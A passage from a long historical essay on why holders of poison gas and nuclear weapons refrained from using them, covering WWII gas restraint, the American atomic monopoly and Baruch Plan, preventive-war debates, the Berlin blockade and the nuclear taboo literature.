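The Americans also had more to fear than Japan's weakness would suggest. As late as July 1945 they believed that Japan could begin large-scale gas warfare, and Marshall worried that it might gas civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea. Britain was also at risk of a German gas attack until Germany surrendered in May 1945. Marshall said in 1947 that the United States had not used gas on the Japanese mainly because Churchill and the British opposed it, fearing that Germany would then gas England. Hermann Goering, the head of the German air force, told interrogators that Germany would have done so. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* likewise treats American gas policy as a product of the alliance. Germany's gas thus gave Japan some protection, whether or not anybody in Berlin intended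 it.

That leaves about three months between Germany's surrender and Japan's in which retaliation was a lesser worry. Supply was an obstacle during those months. For Kyushu, the planners wanted 32,000 tons of chemical weapons just to be able to retaliate for sixty days, and they estimated that using gas first would take about four times as much. The atomic bomb arrived before they had to decide. The Pacific war shows that one president's hostility to gas could restrain a country with an overwhelming advantage, but three months is too short to tell whether the restraint would have lasted without him.

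### A monopoly that Germany did not recognise

Germany alone had nerve agents, which kill by disrupting the nerves that control the muscles, including those used in breathing. It made tabun and sarin, and filled bombs and shells with tabun. The Allies had nothing similar, and they had no confirmed intelligence about the German work until they captured tabun weapons in April 1945. Even then, many of their experts thought little of tabun, and they grasped its importance only after discovering the research on sarin.

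The Germans doubted that they alone had nerve agents. According to SIPRI, American publications had stopped mentioning insecticide research, and the Germans supposedly took this as a sign that the United States had discovered nerve agents, which are chemically related to some insecticides. In fact the Americans were keeping DDT secret. German experts also found unfamiliar chemicals in the charcoal of captured Allied gas masks. The Allies had added these to protect against hydrogen cyanide, but the Germans suspected they were a defence against a new class of weapon. The Soviet Union worried the Germans most, because a long-established group of chemists at Kazan worked on the same family of compounds as the nerve agents, and Germany used a reaction named after one of these chemists to make sarin.

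The evidence that Germany overestimated Allied chemistry is reasonably good, since it comes from several sources, including the US Army's official historians. The evidence for the DDT story is weaker, and SIPRI describes it only as an often-repeated story. It is also unclear how much the mistaken belief affected Hitler's decisions. Some Nazi leaders saw nerve agents as an advantage. In the autumn of 1944 the party official Robert Ley told Speer that the Führer had to use the "new poison gas", and Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, urged Hitler to do so. Hitler then wondered aloud whether the West might tolerate gas against the Soviet army, but none of the officers present agreed and he dropped the subject. Speer argued against gas because the Allies had air superiority, and that argument would have been just as strong if he had known that they had only mustard gas and other older agents.

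Even so, the belief that the Allies also had nerve agents probably made German officers more cautious. Counting the countries that hold a weapon can therefore be misleading, because a government that expects retaliation is deterred whether or not the enemy can deliver it. Germany was the only holder of nerve agents but planned as if it were one of a few. It also kept them secret from the Allies, so it gained none of the bargaining power that a monopoly is supposed to bring. Restraint that depends on overestimating the enemy's weapons is precarious, because better intelligence could end it.

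### Submarines, bombers and gas

Another difficulty with fear of retaliation as an explanation is that it did not stop either side from bombing cities, which Overy calls a paradox. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro examined this problem by comparing three methods of warfare that governments had singled out as inhumane between the wars: submarine attacks on merchant ships without provision for the people aboard, the bombing of civilians, and gas. In 1939 both Britain and Germany wanted to keep limits on all three, but by the end of 1940 only the limit on gas was left.

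The same two countries held all three weapons and fought the same war with them, so neither the number of holders nor the stakes can explain why the limits fared differently. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, attributes the result to military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. A service prepares to use a banned weapon that suits those beliefs and treats an accidental breach by the enemy as a provocation, but it plays down even serious incidents when the weapon does not suit them.

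Restraint broke down first in submarine warfare. Britain and Germany had reaffirmed in 1936 that submarines must not sink merchant or passenger ships without providing for the safety of those aboard, and Hitler ordered his captains to obey this rule because he hoped to keep Britain and the United States out of a wider war. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia*, and 112 people died. The captain claimed to have mistaken it for an armed cruiser, though the evening was clear and he was close enough to see that it had no guns. Legro blames the captain's training, because the German submarine service had taught its crews to attack trade aggressively and had explained the legal procedure to them only on the eve of war. By October Germany was sinking British merchant ships largely without restriction.

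The Royal Navy relied on battleships and had not trained its submarines to attack merchant ships. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* found the German liner *Bremen* within easy range. Its captain surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the law required, but a German aircraft drove him off. Britain kept to these restrictions until the spring of 1940.

With bombing, the roles were reversed. Lamberth and Scharre say one accidental German bombing of London ended the restraint, but their account omits earlier events. British aircraft hit Mönchengladbach, in western Germany, on the night of 11 May 1940, possibly by mistake, and the government approved a bombing offensive against Germany four days later. Germany did not retaliate against Britain. Its air force existed mainly to support the army, which was then conquering France, and Hitler reportedly dismissed the first raids as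 somebody losing his head. Only twelve bombers took part in the stray raid on London in August, which killed four people, but Churchill, who had been discussing an attack on Berlin since July, called for one the next day. The Royal Air Force had believed for twenty years that bombing would break an enemy's morale, and in 1940 it had few other ways of attacking Germany.

Neither the British nor the German forces liked gas. British officers resented the civilian chemists who came with it, and the air force did not want gas to displace explosives and incendiaries. German commanders prized speed and initiative, which gas hindered. Both sides therefore let incidents pass. When mustard gas killed one or two German soldiers at a Polish bridge in September 1939, the German army assumed that Poland's high command had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, stopped the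 foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In the summer of 1941 the German army received five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve men had mustard burns, but it decided that the evidence was insufficient. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship at Bari, in Italy, that was carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. The gas contributed to many deaths, but the Allies tried to hide its presence and did not use the disaster as a pretext for gas attacks.

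Legro scores four theories against seven such cases, and military culture predicts the outcome in all seven. The assumption that armed forces always push for escalation predicts three, and theories based on the confusion of battle and on mutual fear predict fewer. But the cases all come from two countries in one war, so they are not independent tests, and Legro did the scoring himself. Culture is also hard to separate from usefulness, since German officers disliked gas partly because it would have slowed their tanks. Reviewers of Legro's book on the same subject noted that he left open whose preferences count and where they come from.

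Legro's evidence on gas also shows a good deal of ordinary fear. Halder seems to have worried that propaganda about the Polish incident would start a gas war. Legro argues that British reluctance to acknowledge Japanese gas attacks in China must have been cultural by June 1944, because India was no longer at risk. But Allied troops had landed in Normandy that month and were still vulnerable to German gas, so the chiefs of staff had a good strategic reason to avoid the subject. Differences in exposure may explain submarine warfare too. Britain depended on imports by sea, while its surface fleet soon drove most German merchant shipping off the oceans. That left Britain few ships to sink in return, so reciprocity was always likely to fail. Bombing fits Legro's theory better, because both countries had cities at risk.

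The 1994 article concentrates on Britain and Germany, and its argument explains Japan less well. The same Japanese army used gas on the Chinese and withheld it from the Americans, even when its own staff wanted to use it in the Marianas. The army's culture can hardly have differed much between the two fronts, and the number of countries with gas was the same, but only the Americans could retaliate.

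## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

On 6 August 1945, three weeks after first testing an atomic bomb, the United States dropped one on Hiroshima, destroying most of the city. Three days later it dropped another on Nagasaki. Early American estimates put the dead at 70,000 to 80,000 in Hiroshima and 35,000 to 40,000 in Nagasaki. Neither Japan nor anyone who might have acted on its behalf had a comparable weapon. Fear of German retaliation had helped to keep poison gas out of the Pacific war, but that fear ended when Germany surrendered in May.

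President Harry Truman may have had little part in the decision to use the atomic bomb. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* summarises Wellerstein's 2025 history, which argues that Truman inherited a project already running without presidential direction, and that nobody seriously debated whether to drop the bomb. Truman did back his secretary of war, Henry Stimson, in taking Kyoto, the old capital, off the target list. Wellerstein thinks that Truman came away believing Hiroshima was a military target, and that the bombing of Nagasaki surprised him.

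The order of 25 July had allowed the air force to drop further bombs as they became ready. On 10 August Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, from The President and the Bomb, quotes the diary of Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, who recorded that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like killing "all those kids". On a memo about the third bomb, General Marshall wrote that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Japan had offered to surrender that day, so Truman gave up little by stopping, but no enemy could have punished him for continuing.

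### Bombs and bombers

After Nagasaki the United States had very few atomic bombs. The counts and yields below come from the Department of Energy (1993), and the information on aircraft comes from *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter in the political scientist Paul Avey's book *Tempting Fate*.

| Year | Bombs | Total yield (megatons) | Aircraft able to deliver them |
|---|---|---|---|
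| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | B-29s only |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | About 30 to 35 B-29s |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | About 30 to 35 B-29s |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | The same until mid-year, then the first B-50s and B-36s |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | B-29s, with small numbers of B-50s and B-36s |

NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* has higher estimates, including 32 bombs for 1947 and 110 for 1948, but the arsenal was small by either set of figures.

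The air force would also have struggled to deliver the bombs. A crew of thirty-nine needed nearly two days to assemble one. In mid-1948 the assembly teams could prepare two a day, so that year's fifty bombs would have taken them twenty-five days. The B-29s could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad, and they would have flown without fighter escorts or detailed information about their targets. General Curtis LeMay, who took over Strategic Air Command late in 1948, ordered a practice attack in which no crew hit its target. About half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet away, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to be effective.

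American military planners meant to use atomic bombs in a war with the Soviet Union. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a series of war plans, named Pincher, Broiler and Crankshaft, which all began with an atomic air offensive against Soviet industry. By May 1949 a committee had concluded that attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of the country's industry but might unite the population and strengthen its will to fight. The historian David Holloway notes that the next war plan therefore assumed that bombing would not stop the Soviet army from advancing.

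These numbers limit how much anyone can learn from four years of American restraint. Until 1948 the United States could have destroyed several cities, but it had no means of finishing the war this would have started. By the time it had bombs in any quantity, the monopoly had little more than a year left, and even then American experts doubted that the bombs would win a war.

### The offer to give up the bomb

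The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted an agreement with the Soviet Union before anyone used the bomb. In 1944 he urged Churchill and then Roosevelt to tell Moscow about the project and open negotiations. He thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he had mainly convinced the president that he might be a security risk. That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior government science advisers, warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

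The most detailed plan for sharing control came from a State Department committee in March 1946. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, chaired the committee and worked with David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They had to deal with how easily a country with a nuclear industry could go on to build a bomb. A 1946 military paper in the State Department's records conceded that there was as yet "no realistic system of inspection and control" that could stop such a country from doing so.

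The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed international ownership instead of relying on inspectors. A United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the uranium mines, the refineries and every plant that could contribute to a weapon. It would supply national power stations with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb. The United States would hand over its plants and bombs in stages. The Authority would spread its facilities among several countries. In effect, the planners were arranging for reciprocity to replace the monopoly if the scheme collapsed, since no single country would be left with all the facilities.

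Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and rewrote parts of it. He opened his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 by offering a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Under his plan, violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. Private companies would keep much of the mining and refining. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

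Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees under the Security Council would then handle the exchange of scientific information and supervise compliance, and the permanent members would keep their veto. Each state would punish violators under its own laws.

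On 31 December the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical value because the Soviet Union held a veto in the Security Council. OSTI's *International Control*, an Energy Department history, describes the plan as dead by early 1947.

### Whether the offer could have been credible

Even if Stalin had been willing to consider a deal, Baruch's terms would have given him little reason to begin. By the last stage, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs, and nobody could then have forced the Americans to hand them over. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could learn what it wanted and then stop the process, giving up little.

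Wallace made the same objection to Truman in July 1946. He argued that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue negotiating. Gromyko's order of steps had the opposite defect, since the Americans would have disarmed before they knew whether inspection worked. The Soviet Union's risk was somewhat greater, because destroyed bombs can be replaced but the location of a secret plant cannot be made secret again once a rival knows it.

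The Americans could have stopped making bombs immediately, without waiting for an agreement. Richard Tolman, Baruch's scientific adviser, examined this option in a memo discussed in Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Weekly Document 14 Tolman on the Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture 1946* (2012). Instead, they built seven bombs in 1946 and exploded two at Bikini Atoll in July, while the UN commission was considering their plan. A halt would have answered one of *Pravda*'s main complaints, although Moscow could have checked it only through its spies.

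Baruch spent much of his effort trying to abolish the veto. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto was irrelevant, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without the Security Council's permission. Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, so he had little room to drop the demand in exchange for concessions.

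A better American offer would still have needed the agreement of Stalin, who in August 1945 had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* traces Soviet policy in late 1946 through his cables with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that his country appeared to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent control and special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The cables show that he took the negotiations seriously, but he may only have wanted a more presentable position. Skobel'tsyn expected any international authority to be American in practice. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

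American politics also narrowed the choices. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko put much of the blame on publicity about Soviet atomic spies, according to a Times Higher Education review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. After that publicity, any plan to give up the monopoly and trust Moscow would have been "political suicide" for Truman. They also argue, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary, that because of the bomb, partial cooperation would protect nobody, and that neither government was ready to cooperate more fully.

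Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, conclude that the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. They can imagine it succeeding only in a very different world, such as one in which Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been equal in both nuclear and conventional arms. Equality would have let the two sides make matching concessions, which counts against the idea that a sole holder is well placed to bargain. The United States had something valuable to offer, but its monopoly also gave the Soviet Union a reason to distrust the terms and to get a bomb before agreeing to anything. One case is not enough to tell how much of the failure was due to the monopoly and how much to Stalin.

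### The argument for preventive war

If the Soviet Union would not accept control, the United States could try to keep its monopoly by force. As Quester reconstructs the reasoning in *Nuclear Monopoly*, an early war in which only one side had a few crude bombs might avert a later one in which both sides had hydrogen bombs. Advocates of this reasoning included the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Blackwell, reviewing Quester's book in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, explains that Russell wanted to make a general nuclear war impossible and would have been prepared to carry out the threat of a one-sided war to that end. Historians still argue about whether he advocated an attack or only the threat of one.

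Quester's list of other advocates includes Churchill, LeMay, the mathematician John von Neumann and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed that the United States give the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed.

The idea also reached the White House through official channels. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the Bikini tests, led by Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence against atomic attack. It wanted the country to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression". Gentile found that the Joint Chiefs of Staff marked these paragraphs for Truman's attention and did not try to discredit them. James Forrestal, the defence secretary,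 described a law that would make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack, although the word normally means a response to one.

Truman never adopted a policy of preventive war. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", he wrote in his memoirs. Gentile warns that this account reflected later ideas about deterrence, and that planners in the 1940s thought mainly about winning a war. The loudest public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. That year the air force removed General Orvil Anderson from command of its war college for recommending preventive war in an interview.

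Quester argues that a liberal democracy such as the United States was incapable of starting so destructive a war unprovoked. The burning of Tokyo and the bombing of Hiroshima do not refute him, because the United States was then fighting a war that Japan had begun. His explanation also fits how guardedly officers discussed the subject.

But the practical objections alone were enough to stop a government with no scruples. The army had demobilised and the public was tired of war. Intelligence officers did not know where many of the Soviet atomic plants were. The Soviet Union could not bomb American cities, but it had about 175 divisions, and American planners expected them to overrun continental Europe within months. The Soviet army could therefore have retaliated for an atomic attack by occupying America's allies, whereas in a simple model where the bomb is the only weapon, a country with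 a monopoly faces no retaliation.

Many officials also saw no need to hurry. Groves compared Soviet industry with an oxcart and American industry with a car, and the Pincher plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. A government that expects to keep its advantage for another decade has little reason to fight for it now. Given all this, the rejection of preventive war is weak evidence of moral restraint, even if Truman sincerely felt it. Quester himself doubts that such a war would have solved the problem for good.

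### The Berlin blockade

The most dangerous crisis of the monopoly began in Germany in June 1948, when the United States, Britain and France agreed to build a West German state and announced a new currency for their zones. Stalin saw this as the start of a hostile bloc backed by German industry. On 24 June Soviet forces completed a blockade of the road, rail and river routes into the western sectors of Berlin. Stalin could have waited about a year for his own bomb, but by then the new state might have been in place.

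Avey argues that the American monopoly failed to prevent this challenge but made Stalin keep it small. The Soviet Union did not prepare for a wider attack. Its aircraft rarely interfered with the airlift to West Berlin, and it did not jam the radars the pilots relied on. Soviet officials kept helping to manage the air corridors. Food and coal still reached the city from the Soviet zone, and in October American intelligence officers judged that this trade met the vast majority of the city's needs. After the airlift succeeded, Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 in return for little more than a meeting of foreign ministers.

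Earlier Soviet conduct fits the same pattern. Stalin dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan in August 1945, withdrew his troops from Iran in May 1946, and let his demands on Turkey lapse later that year. Soviet leaders feared the bomb. Gromyko recalled that the general staff had "their heads in their hands" at the news of it, and Stalin said in 1950 that a few bombs could destroy Moscow. Six days into the blockade, the Soviet leadership approved new air defences, mainly for Moscow.

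Avey admits that no document shows Stalin weighing an American atomic attack when he made decisions about Berlin. Stalin had other reasons for caution, including the damage from the Second World War and the size of the American economy. At first he also had no need to escalate, because officials on both sides doubted that aircraft could supply a city of that size. His decision to give way after the airlift worked is better evidence that he feared war, but it does not show whether he would have feared war much less if the Americans had had only conventional weapons.

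The Americans were cautious too. In July they announced that they would send sixty B-29s to Britain. This looked like an atomic threat, but none of the aircraft could carry an atomic bomb, and the Soviets probably knew it.

If Avey is right, the monopoly restrained the Soviet Union more than the United States. This deterrence was a benefit, but it depended on American power rather than a shared rule. The monopoly may also have made negotiation harder. Holloway, whose conclusion Avey adopts, thinks it probably made the Soviet Union less willing to use force, because it feared war, and less willing to compromise, because it feared looking weak. Molotov took a hard line with the Americans in London in September 1945 to avoid looking weak.

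### Custody without a rule

Truman did more to restrict who could use the bomb than to limit when they could use it. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 gave the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of the country's fissionable material, and the armed forces could receive weapons only on the president's order. Truman kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime, and few officials knew how many there were. Lauder reports in *The Burden of the Bomb* that Wellerstein believes Truman gathered this authority to himself to make sure nobody used the bombs again.

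The decision to use the bomb rested with the president, much as public controversy before 1939 had made the use of poison gas a decision for heads of government. The military therefore needed approval from Truman, who was reluctant to give it, although another president could have used the same authority more freely.

Truman also refused to promise that he would never use atomic weapons. In September 1948, during the blockade, he approved the conclusions of the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*. The council said the armed forces must be ready to use the bomb in a war, but thought it impossible to decide when and in what circumstances to use it until war was imminent. Truman told Forrestal that he prayed he would never have to make the decision, but that he would make it if necessary.

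Some of Truman's officials expected voters to press for the bomb's use. Allen (1948), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs (Allen)*, warned that the public might force a reluctant president to use it, because people would not accept casualties that a shorter war could have avoided. Allen saw no sign among Americans in 1948 of the nuclear taboo that Nina Tannenwald and others have since written about.

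The Soviet Union, which did not yet have the bomb, campaigned hardest against it. From 1946 Andrei Zhdanov, one of Stalin's closest deputies, directed propaganda meant to make any American use of the weapon politically damaging, while Soviet scientists worked to build one. Whatever Zhdanov's motives, the campaign may have helped to make the bomb disreputable. In the 1920s, manufacturers who exaggerated the horrors of gas had helped to ban it without intending to.

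The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The United States had not used the weapon since 1945, but Stalin does not seem to have concluded that it had accepted a norm against using it. He appears to have given more weight to Hiroshima than to the four years of restraint that followed. He remarked that if the Soviet bomb had come a year or eighteen months later, "we perhaps would have gotten it 'tested' against ourselves".

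## Nuclear weapons with several holders, 1949 to 2026

The Soviet test ended the American monopoly, but mutual deterrence took much longer to develop. In 1950 the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs and no dependable way to deliver them to American cities. North Korea, which invaded South Korea that June, and China, which entered the war in the autumn, had no nuclear weapons. The Korean War was therefore close to a case of one-sided possession, although the Soviet Union might have retaliated against American allies.

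On 30 November 1950, with Chinese troops driving the Americans south, Truman told reporters that his government was considering using the atomic bomb. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington to object. In April 1951 Truman released nine bombs to the air force in case the war spread, but he never ordered it to use them. Planners wanted to keep a limited stock for a war in Europe, and Korea offered few targets that conventional bombs could not destroy. A strike that failed to stop the Chinese would also have made the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, adds that Truman recoiled from using the bomb.

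The Korean War is only a moderate test of restraint, because the Americans badly needed a decisive weapon in the winter of 1950 but it is doubtful that the bomb was one. The war mattered more as a precedent. In 1953 the new Joint Chiefs worried that fighting for three years without using the bomb had set the wrong example, and they asked for a clearer decision on whether they could use it in the next war.

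### Dulles and the ordinary bomb

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953 and wanted a cheaper defence than large armies. That October he approved a policy paper, NSC 162/2, which made nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". In December 1954 NATO accepted the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones meant for the battlefield, against a Soviet conventional attack.

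The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, saw that this policy faced a moral obstacle as well as a military one. "Somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo", he told the National Security Council three weeks before Eisenhower approved the paper. For the next five years he attacked what he called the "false distinction" between nuclear and conventional weapons. In 1957 he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that new weapons could confine their blast and radiation largely to the target. Meanwhile Western governments put peace groups under surveillance and spread reassuring information about radiation, some of which they knew to be false.

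The campaign failed. In May 1957 Dulles admitted that if the United States used nuclear weapons in a local war, the world would see it as a ruthless military power, as it had seen Germany. A year later Eisenhower estimated that two-thirds of the world and half of Americans opposed his policy of threatening massive nuclear retaliation. Neither man shared the taboo, and Dulles still expected public opinion to change. Their complaints are good evidence that the constraint existed, because they had reason to wish it didn't. It is less certain how much it affected their decisions, because public opinion may have given Eisenhower a convenient reason to refuse generals whose plans he already disliked.

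### Who made the taboo

Tannenwald argues that the nuclear taboo grew under pressure from people and countries without the bomb, against the wishes of the American government. In her account, the taboo covers only the first use of nuclear weapons.

In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched a petition to ban nuclear weapons, and 500 million people signed it. The petition served Soviet strategy, as Zhdanov's earlier propaganda had. A much broader movement followed the first American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Open-air tests were scattering radioactive material around the world, and scientists had already found strontium-90, which can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. Groups such as Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament held mass meetings, and some protesters sailed into the testing zones. People began to think of the bomb as a poison as well as an explosive.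 From the mid-1950s most Americans told pollsters that their country should not use nuclear weapons first.

The United Nations had encouraged the comparison with poison. In 1948 one of its commissions defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons. From 1961 the many newly independent countries in the General Assembly passed resolutions that called the use of nuclear weapons a crime against humanity. The United States voted against them but had to keep defending its position.

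The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 under this pressure. Testing resumed in 1961, and in 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. By Tannenwald's account, the stalemate between the superpowers began to matter only around this time. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but even a few Soviet missiles could have destroyed American cities. Afterwards the two governments set up a direct communications link and began to negotiate limits on their arsenals. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, privately opposed ever using nuclear weapons first, although NATO still threatened to do so.

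The dates support Tannenwald, since Dulles was complaining about a taboo in 1953, years before the Soviet Union could devastate the United States. But deterrence may still have played a part. Soviet aircraft could reach Western Europe and Japan well before they could reliably reach Chicago, and the Soviet army still threatened Europe, as it had during the American monopoly. Attlee's journey to Washington shows how much this danger could worry exposed allies. Tannenwald's evidence is also mostly American, and she acknowledges that Soviet beliefs are hard to establish.

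Her history gives some support to people who favour concentrated possession. She credits Truman with treating the bomb as a special weapon while he alone had it, and thinks the taboo might never have developed if Eisenhower had been president first. She also argues that the slow spread of nuclear weapons gave the taboo time to take root. But the leading holder resisted the taboo, and most of the moral pressure behind it did not come from the holders.

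### Prudence, reputation and Waltz

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, calls the record a "tradition of nonuse" that rests mainly on prudence. T. V. Paul took a similar view in his 2009 book, *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, and emphasised reputation. A government that used the bomb against a weaker enemy would alarm its allies, give other countries a reason to build their own, and set a precedent that might later be followed against it. These consequences would follow even if the victim could not retaliate, so they could restrain a country with a nuclear monopoly. But they depend on circumstances, and a desperate government might accept them.

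Reputation is difficult to separate from a taboo, because using the bomb damages a country's reputation mainly if others think it wrong. The difference would be clearest after a violation, when a tradition that rests on precedent should weaken, whereas people who hold a taboo may condemn the violator and keep to the rule. Tannenwald expects the nuclear taboo to be sturdier than a tradition but concedes that even a limited nuclear attack might destroy it. By the standard of durability used for the other weapons, the norm has survived the arrival of eight more holders, but its ability to survive a violation is untested because no country has used a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki.

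Kenneth Waltz thought that restraint had little to do with morality. In a 1981 essay subtitled *More May Be Better*, he argued that nuclear weapons make war between their owners so dangerous that even reckless governments become careful. He thought a country could deter a rival with a larger arsenal as long as a few of its own weapons would probably survive a surprise attack, because no prize is worth the loss of several cities. Waltz concluded that a slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries would make the world more peaceful, though he feared a rapid one.

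Sagan, who debated Waltz in a co-written book, replied that armed forces do not act like the calculating individuals in this theory. Officers may favour preventive war, leave weapons exposed to attack, or lose track of what their own warning systems are doing. Each new nuclear state adds more officers and warning systems that could fail in these ways. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

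Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using a nuclear weapon in any year, independently of the others. Over fifty years, the chance that at least one of nine holders does so is 1 − 0.999^450, or 36 per cent. With twenty-five holders it is 1 − 0.999^1250, or 71 per cent. For the larger group to be as safe as the smaller one, each member's annual risk would have to fall to about 1 in 2,800. Waltz believed that deterrence could reduce the risk that much, and between two hostile neighbours it might, but it would have to do so for nearly all twenty-five holders at once.

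India and Pakistan have supplied the best evidence since both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. They fought a limited war over the Kargil heights in Kashmir the next year and exchanged air and missile strikes for four days in May 2025. Both conflicts stayed small, as Waltz would predict, but the weapons did not prevent either one. Tannenwald notes that both governments have repeatedly made nuclear threats. Pakistan, whose conventional forces are weaker, refused to match India's 1999 promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

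### Wars against countries without the bomb

The nuclear powers have fought many wars against opponents without nuclear weapons, and direct reciprocity cannot explain their restraint in these wars. The United States lost more than 58,000 soldiers in Vietnam without using the bomb. In early 1968 General William Westmoreland, the American commander, began planning to have nuclear weapons available during the siege of the base at Khe Sanh. President Lyndon Johnson ordered him to stop. In April 1972 President Richard Nixon suggested to Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that they use a nuclear bomb on North Vietnam. Kissinger thought it would be too much. Tannenwald argues that neither Nixon nor Kissinger personally felt the taboo against using nuclear weapons, but that both knew other people's belief in it constrained them.

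Fear of retaliation persisted in Vietnam, though, because North Vietnam's allies, the Soviet Union and China, both had nuclear weapons. In a 1967 study for the American government, four scientists concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would do little good against troops scattered in the jungle. They also warned that if the other side obtained such weapons, American bases and ports would be far better targets than those troops.

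Argentina had no such ally when it seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in April 1982. Britain's nuclear arsenal had failed to deter the invasion, and Britain did not use it or openly threaten to. Some of the ships sent south carried nuclear depth charges, which the navy moved to other vessels to keep them away from the fighting. Britain expected to win with conventional forces and did so in ten weeks. It could hardly have used nuclear weapons on islands it was trying to recover, and a nuclear attack on the Argentine mainland would have been far out of proportion to the dispute.

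The United States was also safe from nuclear retaliation in 1991, when it drove Iraq out of Kuwait. General Colin Powell, its most senior military officer, had his staff examine tactical nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. He later wrote that seriously damaging one armoured division would have taken a considerable number of nuclear weapons, and that he had the analysis destroyed. President George H. W. Bush privately decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used gas, while his officials let the Iraqis fear that he would. His decision suggests that American restraint did not depend only on Iraqi restraint, but the Americans also had conventional forces that could answer a gas attack.

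These wars do not provide a clean test of the taboo. The need was greatest in Korea and Vietnam, but the enemy in both wars had a nuclear-armed ally. Retaliation was least likely in the Falklands and Iraq, where the nuclear power was winning without the bomb. The Soviet defeat in Afghanistan in the 1980s comes closest to combining great need with little risk of retaliation, but guerrillas in the mountains were poor targets. The record counts against the view that only an enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons restrains a nuclear power. It does not show what a government would do if it were losing and a few bombs would clearly save it.

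### How Americans answer when the bomb would help

Survey researchers have put a version of that choice to ordinary Americans. According to Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011), which reported an early version of the research, they started from the idea that if something is taboo, changing its costs and benefits should not easily change people's view that it is wrong.

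Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, had people read an invented news story about terrorists building a nuclear weapon in Syria. The president could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either would kill a similar number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance, depending on the version. About a fifth of people preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally effective, and about half did when it was twice as likely to work. Those who opposed it seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that other countries might use against the United States or its allies, a concern closer to Paul's theory than to a taboo.

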